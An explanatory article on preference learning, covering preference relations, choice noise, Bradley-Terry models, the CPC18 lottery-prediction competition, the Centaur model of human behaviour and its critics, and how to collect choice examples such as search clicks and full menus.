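# Learning Preferences from Examples to Predict an Agent's Decisions

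## Choices, preferences and example sets

Preference learning is the branch of machine learning that models what someone prefers from a record of what they compared, ranked, rated or chose. The model then predicts choices that are not in the record. *Preference Learning* (Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier, 2010), the first book devoted to the subject, describes two typical uses: predicting the preferences of a new individual, and predicting those of the same individual in a new situation. Familiar examples include search engines that order their results by what earlier users clicked on and shops that recommend products. The underlying ideas are older than machine learning and come from psychology, economics and the statistics of tournaments.

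### Agents, options and preferences

An agent is anyone or anything that makes choices, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Options are the things an agent can choose, and a menu is the set of options available on a particular occasion. The options on a menu must exclude one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of the statement that someone prefers having a dog to having a cat. This statement is ambiguous until we know whether the person could have both and whether there is already a cat in the house.

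A preference relation describes how an agent compares each pair of options. The usual starting point is the weak relation "X is at least as good as Y". If X is at least as good as Y but Y is not at least as good as X, the agent strictly prefers X. If each is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. (Philosophers dispute whether a preference is a state of mind or only a pattern in choices, but the formal definitions work with either view.) Most theory assumes that the relation is complete and transitive. It is complete if, for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. It is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is also at least as good as Z.

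Real agents can violate both completeness and transitivity. A person may be unable to say whether losing the pyramids would be worse than losing the giant panda, and a shopper who has found a favourite among five objects has no need to rank the other four. A well-known example of intransitivity involves a thousand cups of coffee, each containing one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so the drinker is indifferent between them but clearly prefers the first cup to the last. Strict preferences can also form a cycle. Suppose each of three boxes holds a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. Box 1 beats box 2 on the red ornament, box 2 beats box 3 on the green, box 3 beats box 1 on the blue, and all other comparisons are ties. When all three boxes are on one menu, each loses to another, so the preference relation gives no prediction.

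The standard argument for transitivity is the money pump. If a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for each swap to a preferred stamp, three swaps can leave the collector with the original stamp and thirty cents poorer. The cycle can then repeat. This is a reason to think circular preferences are irrational, but someone predicting choices needs evidence about whether people actually have such preferences, which the argument doesn't provide.

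Given a complete and transitive relation, the predicted choice from a menu is the option at least as good as every other one there. This implies a testable rule, that an option the agent chooses from a large menu should also be the choice from any smaller menu that contains it. Erna, a polite dinner guest in the encyclopedia entry, breaks the rule. When offered the last apple in the basket or nothing, she takes nothing, but when offered an apple, an orange or nothing, she takes the apple. No single ranking of apple, orange and nothing reproduces both choices, though a ranking could do so if "the last piece of fruit" counted as a different option from "an apple". *Choice, Preferences and Utility*, a set of lecture notes from Columbia University, states the general result that, for a finite set of options, an agent's choices from all possible menus fit a complete and transitive preference relation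 exactly when they satisfy this rule and a second one. The second rule is that if two options tie as choices from a small menu, then either both or neither are choices from any larger menu that includes the small one.

A utility function gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. With finitely many options, such a function exists exactly when the preference relation is complete and transitive. As long as the agent knows what each option will bring, only the order of the numbers matters. *A Reconsideration of the Theory of Value* (Hicks and Allen, 1934) points out that successive positions on a scale of preference can be numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, and nothing in the person's behaviour could favour one series over the other. The spacing matters when options are gambles. If three lunches, A, B and C, have utilities 3, 2 and 1, an agent who goes by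 average utility is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C. If the utilities are 100, 2 and 1 instead, the order is the same, but the agent takes the toss.

### Ninety lunch choices

Now let an agent actually compare the three lunches, two at a time, 30 times per pair.

| Pair | Comparisons | First lunch chosen | Second lunch chosen | Share for the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
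| A or B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| B or C | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0.67 |
| A or C | 30 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |

The majority choices rank A over B over C, without a cycle. But a utility function with this ranking predicts A over B on every occasion, and is wrong on ten of them. Over all three pairs, it predicts 64 of the 90 choices correctly, and no other ordering does better. The remaining 26 choices are choice noise, which is variation in an agent's choices between the same options on different occasions.

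In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory on this variation. He noted that an observer who repeatedly compares the same two handwriting specimens does not always prefer the same one. He proposed that each specimen produces an impression of excellence that fluctuates around a most common value, and that the observer picks whichever specimen makes the stronger impression at that moment. On this account, lunch A can have the higher usual appeal and still lose to B on a day when A's appeal is unusually low or B's is unusually high. "The agent prefers A to B" then means that the agent is more likely to choose A than B. The variation also helps show how far apart the options are. A won 24 times against C but only 20 times against B, which suggests that C lies further below A than B does. Perfectly consistent choices could not have shown this difference.

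The experimenter has to repeat each comparison to estimate such proportions. Thurstone's later paper *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* describes the ideal as one observer judging each pair several hundred times. Thirty judgments per pair is modest by comparison. If the choices are independent, a share of 20 in 30 has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

The same 20 in 30 could also come from thirty people who each chose once, twenty of whom would always take A. Thurstone extended the theory from one observer to a group only by adding an assumption, which is safe as long as the group "is not split in some curious way" by prejudice for or against particular features. In the lunch data, one agent makes all 90 choices, so the variation is within that agent.

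### Stated and revealed preferences

A stated preference is one the agent reports without facing the consequences, as when someone ticks "A" on a questionnaire. A revealed preference is inferred from a choice whose consequences the agent does face, as when the agent orders A, pays for it and eats it. The table of counts would look the same in either case, so a record of choices should include how they were made.

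Economists have a formal version of the second idea. In its simplest form, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, X is at least as good as Y if the agent chooses X from some menu that also contains Y. This rule fails when applied literally to repeated choices. The agent chose A over B at least once and B over A at least once, so the rule implies that each is at least as good as the other and that the agent is indifferent between them. The same holds for the other two pairs. The rule would treat a 24 to 6 split the same as a 15 to 15 split. Noisy choices therefore require a probabilistic model.

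### The learning problem

The standard problem is to fit a model to an example set, which consists of recorded comparisons, rankings or choices, and then test it on held-out choices that were not used in the fitting. The two-part survey *Preference learning and multiple criteria decision aiding* (Hüllermeier and Słowiński, 2024) explains that this test is necessary because strong performance on the examples does not normally imply strong performance on new cases. A flexible enough model can overfit, bringing its error on the examples close to zero by fitting the noise along with the preference.

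In the lunch example, one might fit a model to 20 of the 30 choices for each pair and hold back the other ten, giving 60 choices for fitting and 30 for testing. A model that only stored the winner of each numbered comparison would reproduce all 60 fitting choices but couldn't predict the test choices. An estimate that A beats B about two times in three would help predict the test choices, even though it would miss many of the 60.

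The usual theory assumes that the examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. Held-out choices from the same 90 lunches meet this assumption about as well as any could. It fails for choices that involve a fourth lunch, choices from a menu of three, or choices in a real canteen when the examples came from a questionnaire. Success in predicting choices of a different kind from those in the example set is called transfer, and a good score on held-out lunches does not guarantee it.

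In the first part of their survey, Hüllermeier and Słowiński discuss the difficulty of asking an agent for its preference model directly. Even to state the weights in a simple weighted sum, a person has to say, for every pair of criteria, how much gain on one makes up for a loss on the other, and that rate has to stay constant. People find this hard, and psychologists have found that they are more confident making decisions than explaining them. Examples of decisions are easier to get, and some, such as choices made on the internet, accumulate without anyone asking for them.

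### What an example can look like

The simplest example is a pairwise choice, such as A over B. A ranking puts several options in order, such as A, then B, then C. A choice from a menu records only the option the agent took, such as A when B and C were also available. A rating scores one option by itself, such as four stars out of five for A.

Rankings, choices and ratings differ in how many pairwise preferences they imply. A ranking of four options gives the order of all six pairs. A choice from a menu of four shows only that the chosen option is preferred to each of the other three, and leaves the order of those three open. Two ratings order a pair of options only if the ratings differ and the rater used the scale the same way both times. One can split a ranking into pairs and treat them as separate comparisons, but the evidence is not quite the same. Separate comparisons of A, B and C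 can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, while pairs from a single ranking cannot, because a ranking is transitive by construction.

Some examples are by-products of behaviour. Both surveys of the field describe the use of search-engine clicks, where the analyst assumes that a user prefers the clicked link to nearby unclicked ones. Hüllermeier and Słowiński rightly call the resulting pairs noisy, since the user may never have looked at the unclicked links.

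### Object ranking and label ranking

A model fitted to the lunch data treats A, B and C only as names, so it cannot predict whether the agent would choose lunch D, or what the agent would want on a cold day. These predictions require an example set that includes features, which are measured properties of an option (such as price) or of a situation (such as time of day). The task depends on whether the features describe the options or the situation.

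In object ranking, the options vary and are described by features, while the situation stays fixed and does not appear in the data. For example, a wine merchant might rank red wines by quality, with each wine described by measurements such as acidity, density and sulphates. The model can be a single utility function that turns these measurements into a score. It can therefore score wines that are not in the example set, and sorting wines by score gives the ranking.

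In label ranking, the options are fixed and the situation varies. For example, a household might keep the same four wines and want to know which to open tonight, given the meal and the hour. The wines are only labels, and the features describe the occasion. The model needs a separate utility function for each wine, which gives that wine's value based on those features. It can rank the four wines for a dish the household has never served before, but it can't rank a fifth wine because it has no utility function for it.

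The lunch example is object ranking if the data include each lunch's price and calories, and label ranking if they include the weekday and the weather. Some models use both sets of features at once. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier distinguish another task, instance ranking, in which the examples are items graded on an ordered scale (such as a reviewer's "reject", "weak reject", "weak accept" and "accept") and the model has to put new items in order.

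### Origins

Several of these ideas arose independently, and some were discovered twice. In 1929, two years after Thurstone's law, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo published a way to rate chess players from their results, available in English as *The Evaluation of Tournament Results as a Maximization Problem in Probability Theory* (2001). It had little immediate effect. The statistician Mark Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928* (many authors date the paper a year early), calls it far ahead of its time and says the field was mostly dormant for the next 25 years. In economics, Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", though *Not a behaviorist*, a study of his early work, finds that from around the middle of that year he was defending a utility theory in which only the ranking of options matters. Ralph Bradley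 and Milton Terry rediscovered Zermelo's model in 1952, and it is now named after them. In 1959 Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice from menus of any size, under which the odds between two options do not depend on the other options available. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace this history and list later uses, from wine tasting and journal citations to the development of large language models. In 2010 Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier reported that "preference learning" was forming as a new branch of machine learning, still without an agreed definition. Researchers still study Zermelo's procedure for computing the ratings. *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026) examines why it can be slow and which variants may be faster.

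## Deciding whether to model preferences or predict choices directly

A canteen that sells lunches A, B and C can plan its shopping by predicting choices directly. If about forty people took lunch A on each of the last ten Tuesdays, forty is a good forecast for next Tuesday. This method predicts future choices from recorded ones without modelling what anyone prefers, and it can be very accurate with enough data and a flexible statistical model. The reason to model preferences instead is to predict choices from menus that have no records, or when circumstances change.

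### A million menus

Twenty options make 190 pairs and 1,048,555 menus of two or more. (Each option is either on the menu or off it, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, minus the empty menu and the 20 menus with one option.) Nobody could record a choice from every menu, but a single ranking of the 20 options is enough to predict them all. If the agent answers consistently, 62 well-planned pairwise comparisons are always enough to find that ranking.

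The advantage of modeling preferences depends on the agent never reversing a choice because of which other options are available. Erna, the polite dinner guest, does reverse her choices this way, so a simple ranking fails to predict them.

Rules other than rankings can also be compact. For example, a diner might always order the second-cheapest wine. From a list with bottles at £15, £20 and £30, this diner takes the £20 bottle. If the £15 bottle sells out, the diner takes the £30 one, although the £20 bottle is still available. No ranking of the bottles fits both choices, yet the rule predicts a choice from every one of the million menus, provided no two bottles cost the same. The need to cover every menu is therefore a reason to have some compact description of the agent, but not necessarily a preference. A ranking is a good description when choices are consistent across menus.

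### When prices or rules change

The argument from change is older and, for many purposes, stronger. In *Economic Measurements for Policy and Prediction* (1953), Jacob Marschak considered a monopolist who pays a tax on output. While the tax stays the same, the firm can find its most profitable output from its own records of output and profit. Once the tax changes, the firm will get the wrong answer from those records unless it works out how the tax enters into its profit. Marschak concluded that how much a forecaster needs to know about the causes of behaviour depends on what is going to change.

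Robert Lucas applied the point to whole economies in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). People save and invest in response to current and expected policies, so a statistical model of those habits goes wrong when policy changes. Many economists concluded that they should estimate what stays fixed when policy changes, above all people's preferences. In computer science, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made a similar argument in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000), a paper on inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour. They described a reward function, which assigns a number to every situation, as more succinct, robust and transferable than a policy, which in their field means a rule that assigns an action to every situation. For example, someone who knows a courier's destination can predict the detour when a bridge closure makes the usual route useless.

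A preference model delivers this benefit only if the examples contain the right information. Suppose lunch A costs £5, lunch B costs £4, and the agent takes A. Leaving noise aside, A must be worth at least £1 more to the agent than B. The canteen then raises the price of A to £7, which is £3 more than B. The agent will switch to B if A is worth £2 more to them, but stay with A if it is worth £4 more. The choices at the old prices fit both possibilities. To predict the response, the forecaster needs either examples in which the price gap varied or an assumption about how much money matters to the agent. Ng and Russell faced a similar problem, since many reward functions fit any given behaviour, including one that is zero everywhere.

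The argument also assumes that preferences stay the same when prices and rules change. That is an empirical claim, and how plausible it seems depends partly on what one thinks a preference is.

### Summary of choices or state of mind

In the view that descends from Samuelson's 1938 proposal, a preference relation summarizes choices. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a modern form of this view in *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2008). They argued that economic models should be judged by evidence about choices, and that findings about the brain can't refute a model that doesn't describe what happens in the brain.

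Daniel Hausman disagreed in *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012). He treats a preference as a judgement that takes into account everything the person considers relevant, and holds that it causes a choice only in combination with beliefs. Romeo takes poison because he thinks Juliet is dead, so his choice isn't evidence that he prefers death to a life with her. Franz Dietrich and Christian List, in *Mentalism versus Behaviourism in Economics* (2016), compare preferences to unobservable entities in physics, such as electrons, which physicists accept because their best theories need them.

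The two views give a forecaster different reasons to expect a preference to hold at new prices. If a preference is only a summary of choices, extending it to new prices is a bet that the pattern will continue, and if it doesn't, all there is to say is that the summary has changed. If a preference is a state of mind, it existed before the price changed and may well persist afterwards, which is a reason to expect transfer. Other evidence also becomes relevant, such as what the agent says or whether the agent noticed the new price. But the agent may have no settled state of mind to find. A person who has never weighed the pyramids against the giant panda may make up an answer on the spot, and a different one next week. The summary view is probably easier to apply to a company, since its choices come out of meetings.

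Both sides need to test whether a model will predict well in new circumstances, because argument can't settle it. Choices between lotteries are a useful test case, because economists and psychologists have been developing theories of them for more than 70 years, and some of those theories don't assume stable preferences.

### The lottery competition

*Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) reports the design and results of CPC18, an open competition held in 2018 to predict how people choose between two lotteries, for example 3 shekels for certain or an 80 per cent chance of 4. The data covered 694,500 decisions by 926 people across 270 such problems. Each person faced 30 problems and chose 25 times in each. For the first five choices in each problem, people had only the descriptions of the lotteries. From the sixth, they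 learned after each choice what both lotteries had paid.

Competitors could fit their models to 210 of the problems. The organisers published the other 60 only after the deadline, and each model had to predict how often people would choose the second lottery in each block of five choices. Forty-six teams registered, and the organisers received 20 models in time.

The organisers converted each model's squared error into an equivalent number of observations, or ENO. This is an estimate of how many people's choices one would have to average to predict the next person's choice as well as the model does. In the lunch example, the observations are single choices instead of people. Suppose the agent's true rate of taking A over B is 2/3 and a model puts it at 3/4. The model's squared error is (1/12)², or 1/144. The average of *n* observed choices has an expected squared error of (2/3 × 1/3)/*n*,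 which equals the model's error when *n* is 32. The model's ENO is therefore 32, and the average of the 30 recorded choices between A and B would on average do slightly worse than the model.

The winning model in CPC18 had an ENO of 23.7. Anyone who could watch 24 people face a problem would do better to use their average, but the model needed to watch nobody. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2 and came 16th. Second place, at 22.7, went to a purely behavioural model without any machine learning, and the gap between it and the winner was well within chance. (The same was true of most of the field: 14 entries did not do significantly worse than the winner.)

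Both leading entries were based on a theory called BEAST, for "best estimate and sampling tools". The winner used gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Its inputs included a description of the lotteries, BEAST's own prediction and 13 features that reflect BEAST's mechanisms. When Plonsky and colleagues retrained it without either BEAST's prediction or those 13 features, it predicted less well. Its final predictions had a correlation of 0.963 with BEAST's, so it is fair to think of the winner as BEAST with corrections.

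### How BEAST works

BEAST predicts choices between two lotteries by simulating 4,000 agents. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* describes how each agent chooses. The agent adds three quantities: the difference between its best estimates of the lotteries' expected values, the difference between their average payoffs in a few imagined draws, and random noise. It takes the first lottery if the total is above zero. An agent may imagine the draws in one of four ways: using the stated probabilities, treating every payoff as equally likely, considering only whether a payoff is a gain or a loss, or focusing on the worst outcome.

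Suppose an agent can either get nothing for certain or take a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.9 and loses 10 with probability 0.1. The gamble's expected value is −0.1, so an agent who considers only expected value refuses it. An agent who also imagines three draws at the stated probabilities will imagine three gains 73 per cent of the time (0.9³ = 0.729). The average of those draws is 1, which outweighs the −0.1, so the agent accepts. If any of the draws is a loss, the agent refuses. Without noise and the other three ways of sampling, the model would predict that about 73 per cent of people accept. The model thus captures a tendency to choose the option that usually turns out better, which carries less risk of regret.

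That pull need not fit any preference relation. For example, three lotteries might each have three equally likely payoffs: P pays 2, 4 or 9, Q pays 1, 6 or 8, and R pays 3, 5 or 7. Each averages 5. P pays more than Q in five of the nine possible combinations, and the same is true of Q against R and R against P. Someone who went only by the chance of getting the higher payoff would choose P over Q, Q over R, and R over P, a cycle like the one with the boxes of Christmas ornaments.

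Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is much closer to a utility function. It assigns each lottery a number independently of the alternatives, weighting the subjective value of each payoff by a distorted version of its probability. Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan (2026) stress in *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* that prospect theory assumes people understand and believe the description of a lottery, whereas BEAST assumes they doubt it and use it to recall similar situations and what worked in them. Ido Erev led the work on BEAST and is not a neutral judge, but the competitions support this point. The problems in an earlier one, held in 2015, included the effects that had motivated prospect theory, yet all the top models shared BEAST's assumptions.

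Plonsky and colleagues also compared the theories on problems with stated probabilities and no feedback, which should have suited prospect theory. They tested each theory alone and as an input to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The comparison included two other theories: decision by sampling, which holds that people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they remember, and the priority heuristic, which holds that people check a few features of the lotteries in a fixed order.

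| Theory | ENO by itself | ENO as an input to a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 15.24 | 16.75 |
| Prospect theory with choice noise | 7.24 | 7.57 |
| Decision by sampling | 3.20 | 4.51 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.97 | 6.13 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.57 | 3.72 |

BEAST did about twice as well as the best version of prospect theory. Without noise, prospect theory's predictions were slightly less useful than watching one person choose. Adding noise made them more useful than watching seven people choose. Anyone who tests a preference model without allowing for choice noise is likely to reject it for the wrong reason.

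These results are a serious problem for the claim that prediction requires preferences, but I have two reservations. The first is that BEAST grew out of the 2015 competition, whose 150 problems came from nearly the same space, so it was tested on problems much like those it was developed on. The second, which seems to me weightier for anyone interested in individuals, is that the models had to predict averages over many people. Even if each person has a stable preference, the averages may not fit any single preference. BEAST simulates such a crowd with 4,000 varied agents, while the version of prospect theory in the comparison had to fit everybody's choices with a single preference.

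*Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2025), the fuller version of the study, names the winning model BEAST-GB and tests it on two large data sets. The model predicted choices more accurately than neural networks trained on extensive data and than dozens of behavioural models. It also remained accurate in new experimental settings, where it did better than using the choices observed in other experiments as predictions. A theory can therefore improve predictions even when data are plentiful.

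### Centaur

Unlike BEAST-GB, Centaur, a language model that predicts what people do in psychological experiments, has no built-in theory of choice. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Psych-101 records each person's session as text: the instructions, what appeared on each trial, which key the person pressed and what followed. Training scored the model only on how well it predicted the key presses.

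Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants and tested it on the rest. They scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to what people actually did. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and a set of specialised psychological models 0.56. These scores mean that Centaur typically gave the actual choice a probability of about 0.64, and the specialised models about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

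Three further tests went beyond the training experiments:

- **A new story.** Psych-101 includes a task about spaceships in search of treasure. On the same task with magic carpets instead, Centaur scored 0.51, the specialised model 0.61 and Llama 0.63.
- **A new structure.** Psych-101 has no experiments with exactly three slot machines to choose from. On one of these, Centaur scored 0.42, Llama 0.62 and the specialised model 0.98, not far from the 1.10 of random guessing.
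- **A new domain.** On logical reasoning questions, which Binz and colleagues had deliberately kept out of the training data, Centaur scored 1.65 and Llama 1.92.

If this reading of the results is right, a model without explicit preferences can transfer, contrary to the argument from change, which implies that direct prediction transfers badly.

Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy comes from understanding the tasks. Xie and Zhu, in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that much of its advantage came from patterns in each person's earlier choices. Centaur beat the specialised models even without any description of the task, and did worse on other tasks when the earlier choices were removed. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either deleted the instructions,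 deleted everything except the key presses, or replaced the instructions with an order always to answer J. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two when only the key presses were left. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and does not understand the instructions, though they also found that it did best with the original text.

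The test with only key presses gives the strongest evidence of the three. Deleting the instructions is a weaker test because it leaves each trial's details and payoffs in place, and those may be enough to work out the task. The test with the instruction to answer J is the weakest. That instruction came at the top of a transcript of a real person who had never seen it and who pressed other keys as well. After a few lines of the transcript, a good predictor should ignore the instruction.

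The Centaur team did not respond when Live Science asked about the objection for its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* The same article quotes Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who thought the critics had done enough "to shift the burden of proof" but had not refuted the wider programme. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) later tested Centaur on new tasks from a larger collection and found that it predicted people better than its base model did, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations. This is evidence of transfer, but it doesn't show which parts of the text the model uses.

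Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, addressed that question with smaller models trained on the same data. They removed parts of the text in 27 experiments and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). Without instructions, the models kept 0.84. When vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" replaced the details of what people saw and won, the score fell to −0.12. With only the earlier choices and a minimal instruction, it was −0.26. Losing the instructions therefore makes only a small difference, but the models depend heavily on the content of the trials. A score below zero is worse than guessing, which suggests that the altered text also disrupted the models' predictions, so these scores probably understate how useful the earlier choices are.

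In the same study, most of the trained models lost their advantage on unfamiliar experiments. All 14 beat the best untrained model at predicting new participants in familiar experiments, but only three beat it on 18 experiments from outside the training data.

Predicting a person's next choice from their earlier ones is also different from simulating a whole course of behaviour from nothing. Binz and colleagues fed Centaur's own answers back to it in three tasks and got results that resembled people's. But *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that in a task where the better option changes without warning, Centaur predicted people's choices well, yet never adapted to the change in some simulated runs. This matters when forecasting the effect of a new price or rule, because at first there are no choices under the new conditions to learn from.

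Other critics object that Centaur explains nothing. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a model of behaviour without cognition, and the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest told The New York Times (2025) that prediction here was "a red herring". Marcel Binz, the lead author, agreed that Centaur does not yet offer a new theory of the mind. For someone who just wants forecasts, the lack of explanation is a problem only when they have to judge whether the model will work in a new setting without knowing why it worked before.

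### When each approach is the better choice

Direct prediction is better when there are many examples and the next choices will come from the same source, as with the canteen's forecast for Tuesday. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision making* (Enke, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger case, in which a neural network trained on over 90,000 decisions from more than 2,400 two-player games predicted people's choices better than the leading theories of strategic behaviour. A chatbot is probably the wrong kind of language model to start with, because Binz and colleagues (2026) found that the training that turns a language model into a useful assistant makes it worse at predicting people. They also found that telling the model a participant's age, gender and nationality hardly helps.

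A preference model is the better choice when examples are few, when the menu will change, or when prices will move and the examples show how the agent responds to prices. The lunch data illustrate the first two cases. The recorded share of 20 in 30 is a good forecast for another choice between A and B. But the table has no entry for a menu of all three lunches, so a forecaster needs some assumption that connects the pairs. Preferences also matter to anyone who wants to help the agent as well as predict its choices, because a model that correctly predicts a person's mistakes is a poor guide to what the person wants.

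The two approaches can also work together. BEAST-GB combines them in one model, and Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve a simpler one. People in an earlier experiment had chosen between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more good ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit where lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur 72.5, so the rule missed a good deal of predictable behaviour. The choices that Centaur predicted correctly and the rule did not all involved people siding with a more reliable expert against the majority. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations, which is still easy to understand, and the score fell to 71.7, as good as Centaur's.

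With either approach, the examples must vary in whatever is about to change. A canteen that plans to raise the price of lunch A should first record choices at more than one price.

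## Collecting the examples

Every example in the lunch data records which of two lunches the agent chose. Such questions are easy to answer, but the forecaster learns little from each answer. A choice between two options carries at most one bit of information, because it has only two possible outcomes. A choice from a menu of four carries at most two bits, and a full ranking of four options carries up to 4.6 bits, because there are 24 possible orders.

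Rankings take more effort, and people may rank long lists less carefully. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had judges rank search results by how promising they were. When the judges ranked the ten or so results on one page, they agreed about which of two results was better 89.5 per cent of the time, excluding ties. When they ranked larger sets gathered from several searches, agreement fell to 82.5 per cent. The researchers suspected that the size of the sets was partly responsible.

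The judges gave rankings instead of scores because people make relative judgements more reliably than absolute ones in many tasks, though not all. *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation* (2026) describes a survey in which respondents guessed the party of one hypothetical political candidate at a time. The researchers thought this was easier than saying which of two candidates was more likely to be a Democrat.

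A forecaster can also ask how strongly an agent prefers one option to another. Bıyık's dissertation on robots that learn from people's comparisons, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), includes scaled comparisons among the possible forms of question. Hüllermeier and Słowiński mention statements such as "I prefer A to B more than I prefer C to D". These give direct evidence of how far apart the options are, which a forecaster would otherwise have to infer from the noise in the agent's choices.

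### Turning clicks into comparisons

Observed choices require no effort from the agent, but they are harder to interpret. In *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data* (2002), Joachims considered someone who searches the web and clicks on the first, third and seventh links. If this person read down the list, they passed over the second link before clicking on the third. The third link is therefore probably better than the second, and the seventh is probably better than the second, fourth, fifth and sixth. This gives five comparisons from one search. The click on the first link adds none because there were no links above it.

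A click is much weaker evidence that a link is good in absolute terms than that the user preferred it to other links they saw. Joachims cites data from a search engine that used three ranking methods of clearly different quality. The average position of the clicked links was close to six with all three, apparently because people click on the most promising links they see, however good or bad those are.

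Joachims tested the comparisons by giving an experimental search engine to about 20 researchers and students and training a new ranking on 260 of their searches. The engine merged the new ranking with Google's so that a person reading down the page saw nearly equal numbers of links from each, without knowing which ranking a link came from. People clicked on more links from the new ranking in 29 searches and on more of Google's in 13. The other 46 searches were ties or had no clicks. Noisy comparisons were good enough to improve on Google for this small group.

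The eye-tracking experiment by Joachims and colleagues tested the assumption that people read down the list. Before clicking on the third link, people had looked at the second 83 per cent of the time and the first 74 per cent. But they clicked on the first link much more often than the second, although they looked at both about equally often. Part of the reason was that they trusted Google's order, which led them to click on high-ranked links even when they had seen better ones.

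The rule from 2002 partly protects against this bias, because it counts a click only as evidence against links placed higher. But every comparison then favours the lower link, so a model could satisfy them all by reversing each list. Joachims also assumed that each clicked link was better than 50 others drawn at random, which kept the learned ranking closer to the original ones.

### Recording the whole menu

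None of this works unless the search engine stores the list it showed as well as the clicks. Other choices also need to be stored with the options that were available. Suppose a canteen's printed menu offers lunches A and B, and the agent takes A two times in three when both are available, as in the lunch data. On 15 of 30 days, A sells out before the agent arrives.

| | Days | Takes A | Takes B |
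|---|---|---|---|
| Both lunches available | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Only B left | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Total in the till records | 30 | 10 | 20 |

A forecaster who has only the till records and the printed menu will conclude that the agent prefers B to A by two to one, when the agent actually prefers A to B by two to one. Fifteen of the 20 choices of B were forced because A had sold out, and a record of when that happened would let the forecaster exclude those choices.

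An agent may also fail to consider an option that was available. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper considered both will infer that they prefer flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In their simulations, being wrong about which options the person considered usually made no difference to how well the robot then acted. The worst errors came when the person had not considered the best option but had considered others that the robot assumed they hadn't. In the extreme case, the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted.

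Sometimes a researcher can reconstruct the menu afterwards. A London travel survey records the trips people made, and a data set in *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) adds the routes, times and costs of the other ways they could have travelled. The menu should also include "nothing" if the agent can decline every option, because someone who must choose between A and B may pick A even if they would rather have neither.

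The record should include the order in which the options appeared and any circumstances that could affect the choice, such as the price, the day and the weather, so that a forecaster can study their effects.

### Which pairs to compare

The comparisons have to link all the options. If an agent compares lunches A, B and C with one another, and D only with E, we can't tell from the answers whether it prefers D to A. Fitting a single scale to such data fails, as the next section explains. Nineteen comparisons are enough to link 20 options in a chain, but then each link depends on one noisy answer. Having several routes between any two options is safer.

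The lunch data are balanced, with 30 comparisons for each pair. Many surveys leave the balance to chance. In *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), 65 people each made about 12 choices between two infographics, which the survey platform drew at random from 18 designs. Each design appeared about 87 times, but there are 153 possible pairs, so each pair came up only about five times. The data are enough to estimate the average effect of a feature such as colour, but five choices are far too few to estimate the choice probability for a particular pair.

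Positions should also be random or balanced, since people may favour whatever is on the left or at the top, and language models have order effects too. Suppose A was on the left in 15 of the 30 choices between A and B, and the agent took A in 12 of those and in 8 of the other 15. The total is still 20 out of 30, but now the forecaster can see that position may matter. If A had always been on the left, the forecaster couldn't separate a preference for A from a preference for the left.

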